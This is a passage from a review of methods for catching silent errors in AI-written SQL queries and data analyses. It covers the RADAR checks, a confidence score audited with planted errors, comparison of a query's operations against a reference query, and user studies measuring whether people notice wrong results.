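Yan and colleagues' RADAR system runs some of these checks while an agent works. The agent chooses from eight kinds of operation, such as loading a table, listing a column's values or running a query, and names the inputs for each. RADAR records each result, including the columns and the number of rows.

Before running a query, RADAR compares it with these records. It rejects a column name that isn't in any input and a filter value missing from a complete list. If a query combines two tables that each have several rows without a matching condition, RADAR prompts the agent to add one or confirm that it intended every combination. When a query with a filter or join returns nothing, RADAR checks the filter values and join keys and reports what it finds. It skips any check it lacks the records for.

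These rules wouldn't reject any of the shop's seven faulty queries, because all the joins have keys, all the filter values exist and no result is empty. But the agent would see the row counts and might notice that 1,050 orders had become 1,250 rows.

Yan and colleagues ran DS-STAR and RADAR with the same language model and found silent errors in 41.8% of the answers that DS-STAR delivered and 28.1% of those that RADAR delivered. Transformation errors fell from 12.4% of answers (about 120) to 3.7% (about 38), but errors of scope or selection fell only from 17.6% (about 171) to 15.6% (about 161). Transformation errors therefore account for roughly 82 of the 116 silent errors that RADAR avoided.

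This is probably because a faulty transformation often conflicts with something in the records, such as when rows multiply, a year disappears or a join has no key. A wrong scope may conflict only with the question. For example, the filter `orders.channel = 'retail'` is consistent with everything RADAR could record about the orders table, and RADAR relies on the language model to interpret the question.

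The audit counts each wrong answer under only one category, so it may exaggerate the difference. If RADAR fixed the join in an answer that also had a wrong filter, that answer could move from the transformation category to the scope category, which would hide some of the progress on scope.

RADAR also explores files differently from DS-STAR, so the comparison doesn't isolate its checks. When Yan and colleagues switched off the checks, along with the feedback and repairs that depend on them, silent errors rose from 289 to 377. When they kept the checks but switched off the detailed exploration, the count rose to 409, about the same as DS-STAR's 405. The checks evidently depend on good information about the data. These totals aren't broken down by error type, so the fall from 12.4% to 3.7% can't be attributed to the checks alone.

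### Planted errors and real ones

Checks appear to work much better on errors that researchers plant than on errors that models make. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) audits the design of a score that a commercial system uses to decide whether to show an answer, show it with a warning or withhold it. Venkat and Anjali founded and work for the company that develops the system, but many of their results are unflattering to it.

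GPT-5.1 answered the 1,534 questions in BIRD's development set five times each. The score combined fixed rules, agreement among the five attempts, and an assessment by a second model, GPT-5 mini, which didn't have the reference answers. Venkat and Anjali then planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, 60 of each kind. When an error changed the query, they ran the new query and had the model rewrite its answer to fit the new result.

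| Planted error | How they planted it | What looks for it | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake table | Used a table name that doesn't exist | Fixed rule | 100% |
| Bad join | Joined on a column with too few matching values | Fixed rule | 100% |
| Code used as a value | Put −1, standing for a missing value, in the results | Fixed rule | 100% |
| Wrong number | Changed a number in the text to one not in the results | Fixed rule | 100% |
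| Wrong period | Moved a year or date by one year | Model | 90% |
| Wrong aggregate | Swapped sum and average, or a count of rows and a count of distinct items | Model | 75% |
| Reversed intent | Reversed a sort order or comparison, or swapped highest and lowest | Model | 75% |
| Partial answer | Left out half the rows or the last column | Model | 70% |

These percentages overstate what the checks added, because the system withheld 33–42% of the same answers before Venkat and Anjali altered them. Among the answers it had not withheld before the changes, it withheld all of those with planted errors covered by a fixed rule and 70–91% of those with errors that only the model checked for.

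The system withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers that GPT-5.1 produced by itself, along with 35.7% of the correct ones. It withheld about 179 wrong answers and 394 correct ones, so more than two-thirds of the withheld answers were correct.

The fixed rules scored 100% partly because the planted errors matched them so closely. The join rule flags a join if less than 85% of the distinct values in each key column also appear in the other, and the planted joins were all below 85% in both directions. The shop's parcels join would pass, since every order number in the parcels table is also in the orders table. A join on two unrelated sets of customer numbers that both start at 1 could pass too. BIRD's databases are also fairly clean, and GPT-5.1 rarely invented tables, so the rules had few real errors to catch.

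The second model flagged 58 of the 60 wrong aggregates, but the system still showed 11 of those answers without a warning, because a single objection often didn't lower the score enough to trigger one. The model's more useful objections were rare among real answers. Only 32.5% of the answers it flagged as not matching the question's intent were correct, but it flagged no more than 5.5% of answers for this reason.

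Complaints about unsupported remarks were much more common and led the system to withhold 30% of all answers. One answer, for example, said that a superpower "appears frequently" based on a single count. Such remarks may deserve criticism, but 71.9% of the answers withheld because of them were correct, almost the same as the 72.9% for all answers.

How often the five attempts agreed with the displayed answer was a better guide to correctness. Venkat and Anjali wrote a new rule based mainly on that agreement and finalized it before testing it on the Spider questions. The new rule withheld 8.8% of correct answers, compared with 49.0% under the old score, but it also withheld a smaller share of wrong answers, 35.6% compared with 54.8%.

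Asking again doesn't help when the model misreads the question the same way each time. For 40 of the 73 wrong answers on Spider, at least four of the five attempts, counting the displayed one, agreed. Asking a different model helps somewhat. Claude Sonnet 4.5 disagreed with GPT-5.1 on 28% of the questions, and GPT-5.1 was wrong on 19% of those, compared with 7.4% overall.

All these percentages depend on a language model's judgement of which answers were correct. When Venkat and Anjali rebuilt the labelling procedure and applied it to the same BIRD answers, measured accuracy rose from 72.9% to 82.6%. Two people checked ten Spider answers and agreed with all ten labels, but ten answers are too few to establish whether the labels are reliable.

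Venkat and Anjali also describe an error that none of their checks would catch. A government organisation asked how many pounds of water it used per year. The model used figures from annual storage reports, which gave the weight of products that list water as an ingredient. The tables existed, the numbers in the text matched the results, and repeated attempts used the same reports. An expert had to explain that "used" meant the weight of the water itself in the products that staff had issued. Of the six checks for the shop, the written statement is most likely to expose this error, if someone who knows the definition reads it.

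Knowledge of the subject can help software too. In *From Questions to Queries to Insights* (2026), a small language model reviewed answers to 300 questions about accident records. Without knowledge of the subject, its reviews corrected two wrong answers and made two correct ones wrong. With that knowledge, they corrected eight and made one wrong.

### Comparing operations with a reference query

Dutta and Moharir check a query's operations instead of its result. They convert the generated query and a reference query into lists of joins, filters, groupings, aggregations, sort orders and limits. The generated query fails if it doesn't run or if it differs from the reference in an important way, such as a missing filter or a wrong grouping key.

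Besides having Claude Haiku 4.5 write its queries directly, they tried two other instructions on the same 100 questions:

| Instruction | Correct answers | Queries that passed | Correct answers whose queries failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the query directly | 20 | 39 | 11 |
| Summarise the operations first | 22 | 43 | 13 |
| Fill in a structured plan first | 24 | 40 | 11 |

The structured plan names the population, period, join key, filters, grouping and measure, much like the written statement for the shop. It produced slightly more correct answers, but the differences are too small to rank the three instructions.

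In the same counts, passing the check was barely related to whether an answer was correct. Across the three instructions, 249 queries ran. Of the 66 with correct answers, 31 passed (47%), and of the 183 with wrong answers, 91 passed (50%). This is partly because the check fails valid queries that use a different method from the reference query, and some of the "wrong" answers may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous question. Reviewers couldn't use this check at work anyway, because they have no reference query.

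### People with extra help

All of these tests measure software, so they don't show how many errors people would find given the same row counts, lists of values or written statements. Ipeirotis and Zheng say the main question their study left open is whether users notice when a query runs without an error but returns wrong results. They propose planting errors to find out.

*WaitGPT* (2024) comes closest to such a test. Twelve postgraduate students judged whether AI-written analyses were free of errors. They always had the code with a comment on each step, and for some analyses they also had a diagram of the steps, which let them open the intermediate tables and see their size. Six students judged each analysis with the diagram and six without it.

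| Error | Correct verdicts with the diagram | Correct verdicts without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted a column stored as text | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Left out a filter | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Left out a grouping condition | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Didn't remove duplicates (two analyses) | 7 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Used the wrong aggregation | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| None (four analyses) | 24 of 24 | 23 of 24 |

The diagram seems to have helped only with the sorting error, which participants could see by opening the table. For the other errors, they gave 19 correct verdicts out of 30 with the diagram and the same number without it. Yet ten of the 12 participants said the diagram made them more confident that the results were correct.

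The task with the missing filter asked for the ten highest-paid current employees, but the analysis included people on leave. A diagram of the steps wouldn't show the missing filter, because it includes only the steps the model took. The table sizes wouldn't help much either, unless the reviewer knew how many employees were on leave.

Participants reached the correct verdict on duplicates 13 times out of 24. This is the closest figure to a human detection rate for fan-out, although the repeated rows may not have come from a join. The sample is small, and a participant could have rejected an analysis for the wrong reason.

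Automatic warnings can also help. In *MUSE*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked 15 people to build prediction models with an agent. Five saw the agent's raw logs, five saw summaries with warnings about suspicious steps, and five used MUSE, which also suggested repairs. Each person attempted two tasks. The raw-log group completed five of ten, and the other two groups completed nine of ten each. All seven failed attempts took the full 30 minutes allowed, so the warnings may have saved time more than they helped people notice errors.

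People fixed an average of 2.8 flagged problems with MUSE and 0.8 with the summaries, although both used the same method to detect problems. They responded least to warnings about the meaning of the data or the subject, asking for only two revisions, even though unverified assumptions about the tables made up 56% of the agents' recurring mistakes. They asked for seven revisions after warnings about how the agent had tested its model, which usually came with an obvious fix. Chen and colleagues don't report how many of the warnings were justified.

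*Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* tested tools that displayed the AI's assumptions in a form users could edit. The 18 participants reported more control than with an ordinary chat assistant, but that doesn't show that they found more errors.

Without such tools, people choose their own checks. In *Vibe Analysis* (2026), 18 people who make data visualisations described how they check a language model's work. Eight said they look for visible errors, five check a few data points, and five look at summary figures such as the minimum and maximum. Only two mentioned comparing the result with a trusted source, the kind of check that exposes six of the shop's seven errors. Some may use checks they didn't mention.
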